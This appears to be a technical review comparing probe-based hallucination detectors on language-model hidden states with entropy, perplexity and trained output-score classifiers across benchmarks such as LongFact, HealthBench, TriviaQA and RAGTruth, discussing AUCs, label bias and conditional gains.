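Linear probes detect hallucinated entities in long answers much better than uncertainty scores do. At the same false-alarm rate, the linear probe detects 65% of the hallucinated entities in the 70B model's LongFact answers, while entropy detects 30%. On HealthBench, the linear probes reach AUCs of 0.856 and 0.873, while none of the three uncertainty scores exceeds 0.67. Results on LongFact++ are similar, with AUCs for the 70B model of 0.894 for the linear probe and 0.739 for entropy.

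With the 8B model, though, entropy beats the linear probe on TriviaQA by 0.938 to 0.918, and detects 86% of wrong answers against the probe's 76%. Semantic entropy is slightly ahead of the linear probe on MATH, at 0.852 to 0.845, but that test has only 500 problems, so an AUC near 0.85 has a standard error of roughly 0.02 and the result is effectively a tie. The TriviaQA test for this model has 2,000 answers, so entropy's lead there is more likely to be real. Across the eight rows, the linear probe's lead over the best uncertainty score varies from −0.02 to 0.23, too much for a single figure to summarize well.

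The LoRA probe has the highest AUC in every row, and headline comparisons usually quote it. Its high score shows that labelled data can turn the model into a good detector, but not that the model's hidden states separated true spans from false ones before training. Without a penalty for changing the model's outputs, the adapters cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 70.9% to 63.4%. A penalty removes this side effect and keeps the AUC at 0.890, but the classifier still reads altered states. Only the linear probe's results show what can be read from ordinary hidden states. On LongFact, the linear probe accounts for most of the advantage over semantic entropy. With the 70B model, it raises AUC by 0.15, and the adapters add another 0.04.

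In this test the detectors are also given the boundaries of each entity, but in actual use a detector would have to find the entities itself. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained one probe to locate entities and another to judge them. They used Gemma-3-12B's answers to LongFact++ prompts, with labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search. They found that separating the two steps was critical for catching a high share of hallucinations. An entropy detector would also need help locating entities, because entropy is high wherever the wording is uncertain.

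### Why short answers suit entropy

A trivia question fixes what the answer must be about, so if it asks who wrote a novel, nearly all the uncertainty at the start of the answer is about the author. In a long answer, the model also chooses which fact to mention next. Suppose a model writing a biography is about to name one of the subject's books, and it divides its probability evenly among eight real titles with different first words. The entropy is $\log 8 = 2.08$, although every title is correct. If the model is evenly split between two birth years in the next sentence, the entropy is only 0.69, so by this measure the true title looks three times as suspicious as the doubtful year.

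MATH fits the same explanation. Its problems also specify what is being asked, but the answer comes at the end of a long solution. Because the solutions have no entities to score, the test gives each solution the score of its highest-scoring token. The entropy score can therefore depend on a single token, among hundreds, where the model could have phrased something several ways. For semantic entropy, Obeso and colleagues sampled ten complete solutions and compared only the final answers, so differences in phrasing don't affect the score. With the 8B model, semantic entropy beats entropy on MATH by 0.852 to 0.782, although it trails entropy on LongFact.

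The way the TriviaQA set was built also favors entropy. The model answered each question five times at a temperature of 1, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right all five times or wrong all five times. They then balanced the two groups. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, the question has a $0.5^5$, or 3%, chance of being kept as correct. If the model is right 90% of the time, the chance is 59%. Nearly all the correct answers left in the test are therefore ones to which the model gives most of its probability, which in short answers usually means low entropy. The filter removes questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, where low entropy would be a poor guide to truth.

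The filter probably makes the task easier for probes as well, and it cannot fully explain entropy's success. The 70B model's questions went through the same filter, yet entropy reaches only 0.842 on them, against 0.948 for the linear probe. The wrong answers left after filtering may be scattered guesses, which entropy catches, or the same mistake repeated five times, which it tends to miss. A larger model may repeat its mistakes more often, but the published figures do not separate the two kinds of error.

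### Transfer to other kinds of text

A trained detector may do well only on text like its training examples. In the earlier paper *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues trained probes to find hallucinated spans in three tasks where the model had to stay faithful to a source. The probes were reliable within a task and reached 95% of their best performance as early as the fourth layer, but they transferred poorly from one task to another, and from errors people had inserted to errors the model made itself.

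The linear probes of Obeso and colleagues do as well on HealthBench (AUCs of 0.856 and 0.873) as on LongFact (0.854 and 0.867), while the AUCs of all six uncertainty scores fall by 0.06 to 0.11. This is good evidence that the probes had not simply memorised the style of the LongFact prompts. The test is milder than it may appear, though, because LongFact++ also covers medicine and the HealthBench labels came from the same annotation procedure.

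MATH is further from the training data. Probes trained to spot false entities in prose have to rank whole solutions by whether the final answer matches a known solution. The linear probes still reach 0.845 and 0.864. They may detect a sign of error common to factual claims and calculations, or something simpler, such as signs that a problem is hard. The test does not compare solutions to equally hard problems, where a probe that detected only difficulty would do no better than chance.

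On Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes transferred better from long answers to short ones than from short to long. Probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUC of TriviaQA-trained probes on TriviaQA's short answers. Probes trained only on TriviaQA stayed about 0.10 behind the long-answer probes on LongFact, however many training examples they had. If the long-answer probes did about as well there as the linear probe in the main test, the TriviaQA-trained probes reached an AUC of roughly 0.75, close to perplexity's 0.760. So on this model, a probe trained without labelled long answers may detect hallucinations in long answers no better than perplexity, which needs no labels.

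### Errors in the labels

The long-answer results depend on how accurately a language model with a search engine labels entities as fabricated or true. In one of several checks by Obeso and colleagues, a person who searched the web independently agreed with the labels on 42 of 50 randomly chosen entities (84%). Because the sample is small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%.

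A larger check used Wikipedia passages rewritten as chat answers, with 904 known errors inserted. The pipeline caught 729 of the errors (80.6%), but it also flagged 15.8% of the entities it extracted from unaltered text. It correctly labelled every extracted span that contained an inserted error, so it missed only errors it had failed to extract. The head-to-head test scores only extracted entities, so it leaves out these missed errors but counts falsely flagged true entities as fabrications.

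The effect on AUC could be considerable. Suppose that 30 of 100 entities are false and that the Wikipedia error rates apply. The pipeline then labels about 24 real fabrications correctly, along with about 11 true entities that it wrongly calls fabricated. Consider a perfect detector, one that ranks every real fabrication above every true entity. It wins all its comparisons for the 24, but against the other true entities the 11 win only half of theirs, if the false flags fell at random. Its AUC would be

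$$\frac{24}{35}\times 1 + \frac{11}{35}\times 0.5 = 0.84.$$

On LongFact, the linear probe for the 70B model scores 0.867 and the LoRA probe scores 0.905. Both scores are higher than a perfect probe could achieve under these assumptions, so at least one assumption must be wrong. Fabrications may be more common than 30%, since the prompts encourage them, or the pipeline may raise fewer false alarms on real answers than on rewritten Wikipedia text, although the researchers expect Wikipedia facts to be easier to verify. The remaining possibility is that the false alarms are not random and the probes have learned to predict them.

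The annotation prompt calls for scepticism about highly specific or obscure claims, and an entity the annotator cannot verify counts as hallucinated. Obscure true details are therefore likely to be labelled "hallucinated" more often than famous ones. A probe trained on these labels could learn to detect obscurity, and the test labels would reward it for doing so. Entropy benefits from this bias only where obscure facts also make the model uncertain. Detecting obscurity is of some use, because models invent more about obscure subjects, but it is a different skill from telling false details from true ones.

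The researchers also had Claude Opus 4, a more capable model, relabel 224 answers. The probes scored slightly higher against the new labels, rising from 0.910 to 0.923 for the 8B model's probe and from 0.933 to 0.941 for the 70B model's. This suggests that the probes had not merely learned one annotator's quirks. It is weaker evidence against a bias towards obscurity, which any annotator that relies on web search might share.

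Labels for TriviaQA and MATH come from known answers, while those for LongFact and HealthBench come from web search. The linear probe's lead over the best uncertainty score is between −0.02 and 0.11 on the first two sets and between 0.09 and 0.23 on the other two. Label bias would produce a pattern like this, but so would the ambiguity of entropy in long text, and both probably contribute. A test set of a few hundred long-answer entities that people had checked carefully, with the unverifiable ones left out, would help to separate the two effects.

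### The repetition on Qwen2.5-7B

In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (December 2025), Liang and Wang repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-7B and added a multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe. They used LongFact and LongFact++ prompts, again with labels from Claude 4 Sonnet. On LongFact, they report AUCs of 0.462 for perplexity, 0.512 for entropy, 0.902 for the linear probe and 0.953 for the MLP probe.

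These numbers are not comparable with the earlier ones, because Liang and Wang score individual tokens, whereas Obeso and colleagues score spans. Scoring by token helps explain why token scores look worthless here next to nearly perfect probes. Most tokens in a fabricated citation follow predictably from the ones before, so their entropy is low, and a token-level test counts each of them as a miss. The span-max rule would flag the whole citation if just one token were uncertain. The choice of unit also matters for probes. For the same model and prompt collection, Obeso and colleagues report a span-level AUC of 0.838 for a linear probe, well below 0.902.

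Other figures suggest problems with the baselines. On TriviaQA, Liang and Wang report an AUC of 0.309 for entropy and 0.300 for perplexity. AUCs this far below 0.5 mean that wrong answers tended to have lower uncertainty than right ones, and reversing either score would give a fair detector with an AUC of about 0.7. In the earlier study, the same two scores reached 0.938 and 0.902 on TriviaQA answers by Llama-3.1-8B. The TriviaQA and HealthBench texts in the repetition also came from Llama-3.1-8B, but the probes read Qwen's activations. A token score from Qwen would therefore measure its uncertainty about another model's words. The "accuracy" column matches the AUC to four decimal places in every row, which is almost certainly a reporting error.

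Comparing the two probes is somewhat more useful because both were given the same test. The MLP probe's higher AUC on LongFact suggests that some of the signal in a hidden state is nonlinear, so a weighted sum can't capture it. But at a 10% false-positive rate, the MLP probe detects 70% of hallucinated tokens and the linear probe 69%, and on HealthBench the linear probe has the higher AUC. The repetition adds very little to the original's evidence about token scores.

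### Trained probes against untrained scores

In all these comparisons, the probe was trained on thousands of labelled entities, while the token scores used no labels. The labels may have let the probe use the shortcut described earlier, learning which types of entity are often wrong. As a partial check, Obeso and colleagues used an automatic tagger to sort the 8B model's LongFact++ entities into types such as dates, people and organisations, then computed the probes' AUC within each type that had at least 200 examples. The AUC was broadly similar across types. A probe that recognised only the type would score about 0.5 within each one, so this shortcut cannot explain the result.

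Narrower shortcuts remain possible because the types are broad. "Date" covers both the year of a famous court ruling and the publication year of an obscure article, and the surrounding text shows which is which. Span length may also be informative. The longest spans often come from relational errors, for which the annotator marked a whole clause, so long spans are probably false more often than short ones. Both cues are available from the text, and a classifier trained on labelled outputs would find them too. A LoRA probe on one model also ranks entities in another model's answers almost as well as those in its own model's answers, which suggests that much of what the probe uses is available from the text.

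The study includes one trained detector that uses the model's output. The researchers showed a model one sentence from its own answer and asked whether it contained a hallucination, using only sentences whose entities were all supported or all hallucinated. This self-evaluation reached AUCs between 0.81 and 0.89 on TriviaQA, but only between 0.58 and 0.68 on long answers. Fine-tuning the models with LoRA adapters to give the correct yes or no improved performance only marginally.

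The fine-tuned self-evaluator did badly even though it also had labels, but this is weaker evidence for the hidden states than it seems. The self-evaluator has nearly the same ingredients as the LoRA probe, with the same language model, trained adapters and labels from the same source. When it answers, it can attend to the states at every token of the sentence in question. It should therefore have access to most of what the LoRA probe extracts from those tokens, so the prompt or training procedure is a more likely reason for its failure than missing information. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt chosen with fine-tuning in mind, or training examples that include reasoning, might do better.

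In these experiments, a linear probe trained on enough labelled long answers ranked fabricated entities much better than entropy, perplexity or this form of semantic entropy. Its lead of 0.15 with the 70B model on LongFact combines the effects of the labels, a training loss matched to the scoring rule, access to the token itself, and any information in the hidden states that is missing from the output. A classifier trained on the same spans, with token scores and text as its inputs, could have the first three advantages too. Obeso and colleagues did not test one, so their results cannot show that the hidden states hold information missing from the output.

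## Detectors trained on output scores alone

A classifier trained on the same labels but given only token scores would be a fairer baseline for Obeso and colleagues' probes than untrained entropy. Several groups have trained classifiers on token scores, mostly for short answers. Except on one sentiment task, training usually raises the AUC by less than 0.10. In the one comparison with a probe trained on the same labels, the classifier and the probe performed about equally well on data similar to their training data.

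### Learning how to weigh entropy

One of the simplest designs is in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*. It assumes an interface that returns the $K$ most probable tokens at each position, with $K = 15$ in the main tests. If the token of rank $k$ at position $j$ has probability $p_{k,j}$, its contribution to the entropy in bits is

$$s_{k,j} = -p_{k,j}\log_2 p_{k,j}.$$

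Adding these contributions gives nearly the whole token entropy. The average over the answer is the entropy production rate (EPR), which needs no labels. The trained version, WEPR, gives each rank its own weights:

$$\mathrm{WEPR} = \beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k\,\bar{s}_k + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma_k \max_j s_{k,j},$$

where $\bar{s}_k$ is the average contribution of rank $k$ over the answer. The maxima serve the same purpose as in the span-max rule. Logistic regression fits the weights to answers labelled right or wrong. With $K = 15$ there are 31 weights to fit, against thousands for a linear probe.

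Suppose two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each at one position, while at another, one token has 0.81 and three others have about 0.063 each. The entropy is 1 bit in both cases, so EPR does not distinguish them. But two ranks contribute 0.5 bits each in the first case, and four ranks contribute about 0.25 bits each in the second. If one pattern accompanies errors more often than the other, WEPR can learn this from the labels.

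On TriviaQA answers by four models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, EPR had AUCs between 0.746 and 0.814. WEPR, the trained version, had AUCs between 0.820 and 0.858, a gain of 0.04 to 0.09 depending on the model. With the same weights, WEPR gained only 0.01 to 0.07 over EPR on another set of trivia questions. WEPR beat SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated samples, in all 12 combinations of model and test set, and beat HalluDetect, another classifier trained on token probabilities, in 11. None of these methods used activations, so the experiment shows what labels add to entropy but not how WEPR compares with a probe.

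Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis*, gave a classifier much more of the distribution. Their detector, LOS-Net, is a small transformer that takes the 1,000 highest probabilities at each position, together with the probability and rank of the chosen token. They also trained networks on the chosen tokens' probabilities and ranks alone, which separates the benefit of training on labels from the benefit of including the alternative tokens' probabilities. The table gives the AUCs on two sets of factual questions, HotpotQA and Movies, and on IMDB, where the language model judges whether a film review is positive or negative.

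| Test set and model | Best untrained score | Trained on chosen tokens only | Trained on the distribution too |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Mistral 7B | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Movies, Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Movies, Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| IMDB, Mistral 7B | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| IMDB, Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

On the factual questions, training on the chosen tokens adds 0 to 0.07, and including the rest of the distribution adds another 0.02 to 0.06. The gain on IMDB is far larger, perhaps because it has only two possible answers and a classifier can learn which one the model tends to get wrong. Learning that would not help detect invented names.

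LOS-Net sorts the probabilities and drops the tokens' identities, so a detector that also uses those identities might do better. What LOS-Net learns also depends on its training data. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues moved a trained detector to a new dataset or model without retraining, it did not beat simple probability scores, but it usually beat them after ten passes through labelled data from the new setting.

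Detection can improve without a trained classifier. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) combine the mean and maximum of the token entropies after calibrating them against a reference distribution. Across eight question sets and ten models, they report better detection than any other single-pass method that needs only output probabilities. Part of a probe's lead over plain mean entropy may therefore be due to using only the mean.

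### Reading scores in order

WEPR's result does not depend on the order of the tokens in an answer. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) instead treats the scores as a time series. For each token, its detector uses the log-probabilities of the chosen token and the 19 most probable alternatives, along with five summary numbers. These include the chosen token's rank, the entropy of the alternatives without the chosen token, and a measure of how sharply the uncertainty has changed since the previous token.

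These 25 numbers go into a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that updates a running vector one token at a time. One copy runs forwards and another backwards, so the vector at each position can reflect the whole answer. HALT then averages the largest 15% of these vectors and turns the result into a probability that the answer contains a hallucination, without locating the error. The network has about five million parameters and was trained on some 60,000 labelled answers.

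Shapiro and colleagues tested the bidirectional GRU on ten groups of tasks, six of which supplied no training answers. It achieved a macro-F1 of 0.670, compared with 0.430 for a logistic regression on summary statistics of each answer. F1 combines precision and recall for one class, and macro-F1 averages it over hallucinated and correct answers.

The gap of 0.24 exaggerates how much better HALT ranks answers, because macro-F1 depends on a threshold and each detector had to use a single threshold across all ten groups. In the World Knowledge group, 80% of the answers contain hallucinations. A detector that flags every answer in this group has an F1 of 0.89 on the hallucinated answers and 0 on the correct ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.445. Perplexity and three entropy scores got this result. They may still have ranked the answers usefully but had the wrong threshold for this group.

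AUC avoids the problem, and the gains on that measure are smaller. HALT scored 0.613 on FAVA, a set of knowledge-intensive answers, and 0.707 on RAGTruth, where answers must stay faithful to a source. The best untrained output scores reached 0.539 and 0.663. Training and order together added 0.07 and 0.04, about as much as training alone added for WEPR.

As a control, Shapiro and colleagues trained a text classifier, ModernBERT, on the same answers without any token scores. Its macro-F1 was 0.619, against 0.670 for HALT, and it trailed HALT most on groups without training answers. HALT therefore does more than recognise suspicious topics or phrasing. But its scores come from running each finished answer through Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model than the text classifier, and other models wrote most of the answers. HALT's advantage may therefore come from the larger model's ability to assess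 existing text, which is a different signal from the uncertainty of the model that generated it.

### Against detectors that use activations

HALT's results against activation-based detectors are mixed. LLM-Check, which computes summary statistics from a model's internals, has one version based on attention and another based on hidden states. The attention version scored higher than HALT on FAVA (AUC 0.682 to 0.613) but lower on RAGTruth (0.583 to 0.707). The hidden-state version scored lower than HALT on both, at about 0.57 each time. In a further test on answers that Llama itself wrote, HALT had the highest AUC on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, at 0.90. TOHA, a detector based on attention patterns, was second at 0.87. TOHA scored higher than HALT on conversational questions (0.84 to 0.65) and news summaries (0.65 to 0.59).

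Shapiro and colleagues took the figures for TOHA and the other rivals in that test from another paper. None of the rivals was a probe trained on HALT's labelled answers, so this comparison is uneven in the opposite direction from Obeso and colleagues' test.

In *Shed-Hd*, Vathul, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained an output-side detector and a hidden-state probe on the same labels. They had Llama 3.2 1B answer biomedical, trivia and quiz-show questions in one sentence each, and GPT-4o labelled the answers by comparing them with reference answers. The output-side detector uses a recurrent network of about 650,000 parameters to process the entropies of up to 64 tokens in order. The probe uses one hidden state, taken just before the end of the answer.

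When the training and test questions came from the same set, the entropy detector averaged a macro-F1 of 0.690 over the three sets and the probe averaged 0.693. On questions from other sets, the entropy detector fell to 0.666 and the probe to 0.614. Most of the difference comes from the biomedical questions, where the probe scored 0.542.

This is the most direct evidence that training on labels can explain a probe's lead, but the design favours entropy. The entropy detector processes the whole sequence with a flexible network, while the probe uses only one position. The probe also uses the final hidden state, which is mathematically closest to the output, so an earlier layer might have added more. The probe's lower score on new questions could partly be due to a badly placed threshold, since Vathul and colleagues report macro-F1, which depends on the threshold, and no AUC. The study also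 uses one-sentence answers to set questions, on which entropy already does well without training.

### Itkin's tests on source-based answers

In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, Itkin (2026) directly compared a stronger output-side detector with hidden states. The comparison used RAGTruth, a dataset in which six models answer questions, summarise articles or describe structured data from a supplied source. Annotators marked the spans that contradict or go beyond the source. These spans cover 5.6% of the words.

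Itkin described each word with 33 numbers. Twenty come from the text, such as the word's length and whether it appears in the source. Seven come from a model that judges whether the source supports or contradicts the sentence. The other six are mainly token scores from TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model that wrote none of the answers. A logistic regression that scores each word separately reached an AUC of 0.730, while a bidirectional GRU over the same features reached 0.840.

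Two intermediate models show where the gain comes from. A nonlinear network that still scores each word separately had an AUC of 0.765, and a GRU trained and tested on words in random order had an AUC of 0.791. So about 0.035 of the total gain of 0.110 comes from nonlinearity, 0.026 from combining evidence across the answer, and 0.049 from word order.

The order of the scores helps detection because hallucinated words come in runs. In RAGTruth, a word is hallucinated 90% of the time after a hallucinated word, compared with 0.6% after a correct one. A sequence model that detects part of a false span can raise its hallucination scores for the neighbouring words, even if their own output scores suggest certainty.

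The span-max rule already provides some of this benefit, because a single high score flags the whole entity. The gain of 0.049 would therefore probably shrink in a test like Obeso and colleagues', although evidence from elsewhere in the answer could still help.

The experiment is much less informative about token probabilities. TinyLlama's entropy alone had an AUC of 0.551, barely better than guessing. In a single training run, the GRU reached 0.832 with the text features alone and 0.845 with all 33 features. Nearly all of its performance therefore comes from the text of the answer and the source, and the experiment did not use the generating models' own probabilities.

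### Why adding hidden states made the detector worse

Itkin then took hidden states from four evenly spaced layers in two of the models that had written the answers, and tested each model on its own answers. The table gives the AUCs.

| Detector | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.543 | 0.574 |
| GRU on hidden states | 0.637 | 0.631 |
| GRU on the 33 features | 0.770 | 0.833 |
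| GRU on features and hidden states | 0.748 | 0.793 |

The conditional gain from hidden states is negative for both models (−0.022 and −0.040). Itkin concludes that the generator's internal representations do not reliably encode whether a word is hallucinated.

Overfitting is at least as good an explanation. Four layers of 4,096 numbers add 16,384 inputs to the original 33. If the GRU takes them in directly, its first layer needs about 6.3 million weights, while the entire 33-feature detector has 121,000. RAGTruth has only about 2,500 training answers from each model. In Itkin's own tests, the detector overfit even with just 33 inputs and training answers from all six models. Enlarging its two-layer GRU from 64 to 256 units lowered its AUC from 0.839 to 0.816.

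Itkin checked whether the choice of layers explained the probes' low scores. For Llama 2, he probed all 32 layers and chose the best one on the test set, which favours the probe. The best layer reached 0.527 with a linear probe and 0.590 with a GRU, against 0.747 for the 33 features on the same answers. A learned average of all the layers did no better. The choice of layers is therefore an unlikely explanation, but each of these probes still had to learn from a small number of answers. CH-Wang and colleagues found that probes could reliably detect unsupported spans within a source-based task, which would be unlikely if hidden states contained almost no signal.

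The external features also benefit from having a source text. About half of them compare the answer with the source, either directly or through the model that judges support. An answer written from memory has no source to compare with, so the 33 features may not outperform hidden states at detecting an invented citation in such an answer.

A smaller set of internal signals did help in a separate test. Itkin ran Qwen3 14B over the source and the answer and computed 160 attention ratios for each word, which compare attention on the source with attention on the preceding answer. Adding them to the 33 features raised the AUC from 0.819 to 0.866 on answers by the four open models in RAGTruth, so a language model's internals can add to what the original features capture. But Qwen wrote none of these answers, and anyone with the source and the answer can compute the same ratios. The gain doesn't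 show that the activations of the model that wrote the answer contain information unavailable elsewhere.

These experiments come from a preprint by a single independent researcher. Their negative result is good evidence against feeding thousands of raw activations into a small detector trained on a few thousand answers, but weak evidence that the activations lack a signal.

### What share of the lead training could explain

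None of these studies trains a classifier on top-$K$ log-probabilities or full logits to detect fabricated entities in long answers. HALT's World Knowledge group comes closest, with factual answers that average 246 words, but the detector classifies each answer as a whole, and the test includes only 36 correct answers. A direct comparison would require training a classifier on token scores alone, with the same spans and span-max loss that Obeso and colleagues used to train their probes.

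Until someone runs that experiment, results on other tasks allow a rough estimate. WEPR gained 0.04 to 0.09 from labels, and HALT gained 0.04 to 0.07 from labels and order together. On LongFact, the linear probe led the best uncertainty score by 0.09 with the 8B model and 0.15 with the 70B model. If training helped token scores as much there, it would close two fifths to nearly all of the gap for the 8B model and a quarter to three fifths for the 70B model. It would close a smaller share on HealthBench, both because the probes led by more (0.19 and 0.23) and because trained scores gain less on unfamiliar data.

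The estimate could be too high, because part of WEPR's gain comes from adding maxima to a mean, and the entropy baseline on LongFact already uses a maximum. It could also be too low, because long answers contain much more harmless uncertainty about wording than trivia answers do, and a classifier trained on labelled examples might learn to discount it, especially if it also receives the candidate tokens as input.

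Using repeated samples would make output-based detectors even stronger. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and Kemal (2026) train one classifier on both semantic entropy and token features. Another relies on token features when all the sampled answers have the same meaning, since semantic entropy is then zero and cannot rank them. If a probe outperformed a detector of this kind trained on the same long answers, labels alone could not explain the probe's advantage.

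## Tests that add hidden states to an output-side baseline

The most direct measure of what a probe adds is its conditional gain, the rise in AUC when its score is combined with the best available output-side detector on the same held-out items. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured this for two models on two tasks in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* and found gains from 0.002 to 0.060.

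### Adding the probe as a single score

Itkin appended 16,384 hidden-state values to the baseline's inputs, and the detector got worse. Li, Ma and Wang used two-level stacking instead. A separate logistic regression first turns each source of information into one score, and another logistic regression then takes a weighted sum of those scores. Their baseline has five scores, and the combined detector adds a sixth, computed from thousands of hidden-state activations.

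Suppose the baseline gives an invented identifier a score of 0.4 and a real one 0.6, which is the wrong order, while the probe gives them 1.2 and −0.5. With a weight of 1 on the baseline and 0.5 on the probe, the totals are 1.0 and 0.35, which is the right order. If the probe's weight were much larger, its mistakes could reverse the order of pairs that the baseline had ranked correctly.

Li, Ma and Wang trained the second level to learn these weights from scores that the first-level classifiers gave to examples outside their training data. A regression on 3,584 activations can fit its training examples almost perfectly, so its scores on those examples look far more reliable than its scores on new ones, and a second level trained on them would give the probe too much weight. They used five test folds, repeated the procedure three times with different splits, and kept all the answers to one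 prompt in the same fold.

The confidence intervals come from a grouped bootstrap, which redraws whole prompts at random, with all their answers, and recomputes the difference between the two detectors on each of 20,000 redrawn sets. Redrawing single answers would make the intervals too narrow, because answers to the same prompt resemble one another. The intervals do not include variation from retraining the classifiers.

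Li, Ma and Wang also fixed the samples, features, splits and rules of interpretation before the analysis had access to the true labels. This protects the main Qwen results from choices influenced by those labels. The Llama results lack this protection, and the paper calls them non-confirmatory.

### Invented identifiers and multiple-choice answers

The two models are Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both compressed to 8-bit precision. In the recall task, each model reads the name and description of an attack technique or software weakness and gives its identifier in the public catalogue ATT&CK or CWE. An answer counts as an error if it contains an identifier that is not in the catalogue and was not copied from the prompt. The task resembles detecting invented citations, except that a real but wrong identifier counts as correct. Qwen invented identifiers in 693 of 8,664 answers (8.0%) and Llama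 in 339 of 8,810 (3.8%).

The other task consists of four-option multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Qwen got 318 of 1,750 wrong, and Llama got 328 of 1,746 wrong. The probe reads hidden states from the layer 70% of the way up the model. For identifiers, it averages the states across all their tokens, and for multiple choice, it uses the state at the answer letter.

The baseline draws on five sources:

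- the answer itself, as an identifier or a letter
- surface features such as length and format
- the text of the answer
- the prompt
- generation signals, which include token log-probabilities, entropy and agreement among repeated answers

It therefore has more information than any single-pass score. Its text classifiers are simple, though, since they only weigh words and short character sequences.

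| Task and model | Baseline | Probe alone | Both | Conditional gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | +0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) |
| Identifiers, Llama | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | +0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | +0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | +0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) |
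| Multiple choice, Llama, full response in the baseline | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | +0.0387 (0.0264 to 0.0515) |

All the intervals exclude zero, so the hidden states added information that these baselines lacked. The size of the gain has little to do with how well the probe does alone. Qwen's probe reaches an AUC of 0.94 on identifiers and adds 0.0016, while on multiple choice it reaches 0.83 and adds 0.0289. Li, Ma and Wang also rewrote each identifier as a sentence stating that it exists in the catalogue, and probed the sentence. The probe's own AUC rose from 0.9438 to 0.9780, but the gain rose only from 0.0016 to 0.0043.

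On multiple choice, the probe alone beats the entire baseline for both models. For Qwen this partly reflects a weakness in the stacking, because the generation signals alone score 0.8256, slightly more than the five sources together. The combined detector leads those signals by 0.023, compared with 0.029 over the full baseline. Li, Ma and Wang had anticipated this and allowed the baseline to trail any single source by up to 0.02. They also set a stricter test, which requires the lower end of the gain's interval to exceed 0.02. Llama passes it on multiple choice, with or without the full response in the baseline. Qwen narrowly fails, with a lower end of 0.0189.

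The last row of the table shows that an incomplete baseline can inflate the gain from adding hidden states. The original baseline contained only the text of the chosen option. Llama usually explains its choice, with a median response of 886 characters, whereas Qwen's median response is a single letter. Adding the full response raised Llama's baseline by 0.022 and barely changed the combined detector's performance, so about a third of the original gain came from response text missing from the baseline. For Qwen, the same change lowered the gain only from 0.0289 to 0.0277.

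The gain also depends on the choice of probe. When Li, Ma and Wang replaced the logistic regression on Qwen's hidden states with a small neural network, the multiple-choice gain fell to 0.0045, with an interval that includes zero.

### How close the baseline is to the ceiling

Qwen's identifier baseline is so close to 1 that even a perfect probe could add only 0.0111. One way to allow for this is to divide the gain by the distance that remained:

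$$\frac{\text{conditional gain}}{1 - \text{AUC of the baseline}}.$$

The denominator is the share of pairs (one error and one correct answer) that the baseline ranks in the wrong order. The ratio is therefore the net share of those ranking mistakes that adding the hidden states removes. It is calculated from the published AUCs, and Li, Ma and Wang do not report it.

Adding hidden states removes 14% of the baseline's ranking errors on identifiers for both models. On multiple choice, it removes 16% for Qwen and 24% for Llama, or 17% for Llama when the baseline includes the full response. For Qwen, misranked pairs fall from 111 to 95 per 10,000 on identifiers and from 1,802 to 1,513 on multiple choice. The largest raw gain in the table is 37 times the smallest, but the largest percentage reduction in errors is less than twice the smallest. So the small raw gains on identifiers don't show that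 the probe was useless there.

These ratios are rough. Dividing the ends of the intervals by the same distances gives 5% to 25% for Qwen's identifiers and 18% to 30% for Llama's multiple-choice answers in the original comparison. A weak baseline can also inflate these ratios, just as it can inflate the raw gain.

### Removing token scores and repeated samples

Li, Ma and Wang removed the generation signals from both the baseline and the combined detector to test how much the gain from hidden states depends on them. On Qwen's multiple-choice answers, the baseline fell from 0.8198 to 0.5684, and the combined detector fell from 0.8487 to 0.8251. The gain rose from 0.0289 to 0.2567 because the hidden states now supplied information that had come from the token scores and samples. For Llama, the gain rose from 0.0596 to 0.2221.

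In this comparison, hidden states add 0.26 to a detector that already has the question, the four options and the chosen answer. A study could accurately report that gain alone, even though its best detector would be worse than the one in which hidden states add 0.03. On this task, most of the probe's contribution duplicates the generation signals, which is unsurprising because the output is a choice among four letters and wording hardly matters.

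Removing the generation signals had much less effect on the gain for identifiers, because the identifier remained in the baseline. The gain rose from 0.0016 to 0.0038 for Qwen and from 0.0040 to 0.0057 for Llama.

The experiment removes single-pass scores and repeated samples together, so it does not show what hidden states add to entropy and surprisal alone. For Qwen on multiple choice, that contribution is presumably between 0.029 and 0.257. The distinction matters in practice because repeated sampling multiplies the compute needed for each answer, while a probe does not.

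### Identifiers that recur

The identifier baseline, a classifier given only the identifier without its context or any token score, reaches an AUC of 0.9826 for Qwen. It does well because the models often repeat identifiers, so it can learn in training which ones are invented and then recognise them in the test. Qwen's 8,664 answers contain only 889 distinct identifiers, 238 of them invented. This shortcut would not work for most fabricated citations. The probe can use it too, because it reads states at the identifier's own tokens. In the experiment with rewritten sentences, about 94% of the test sentences also appeared word for word in the training data.

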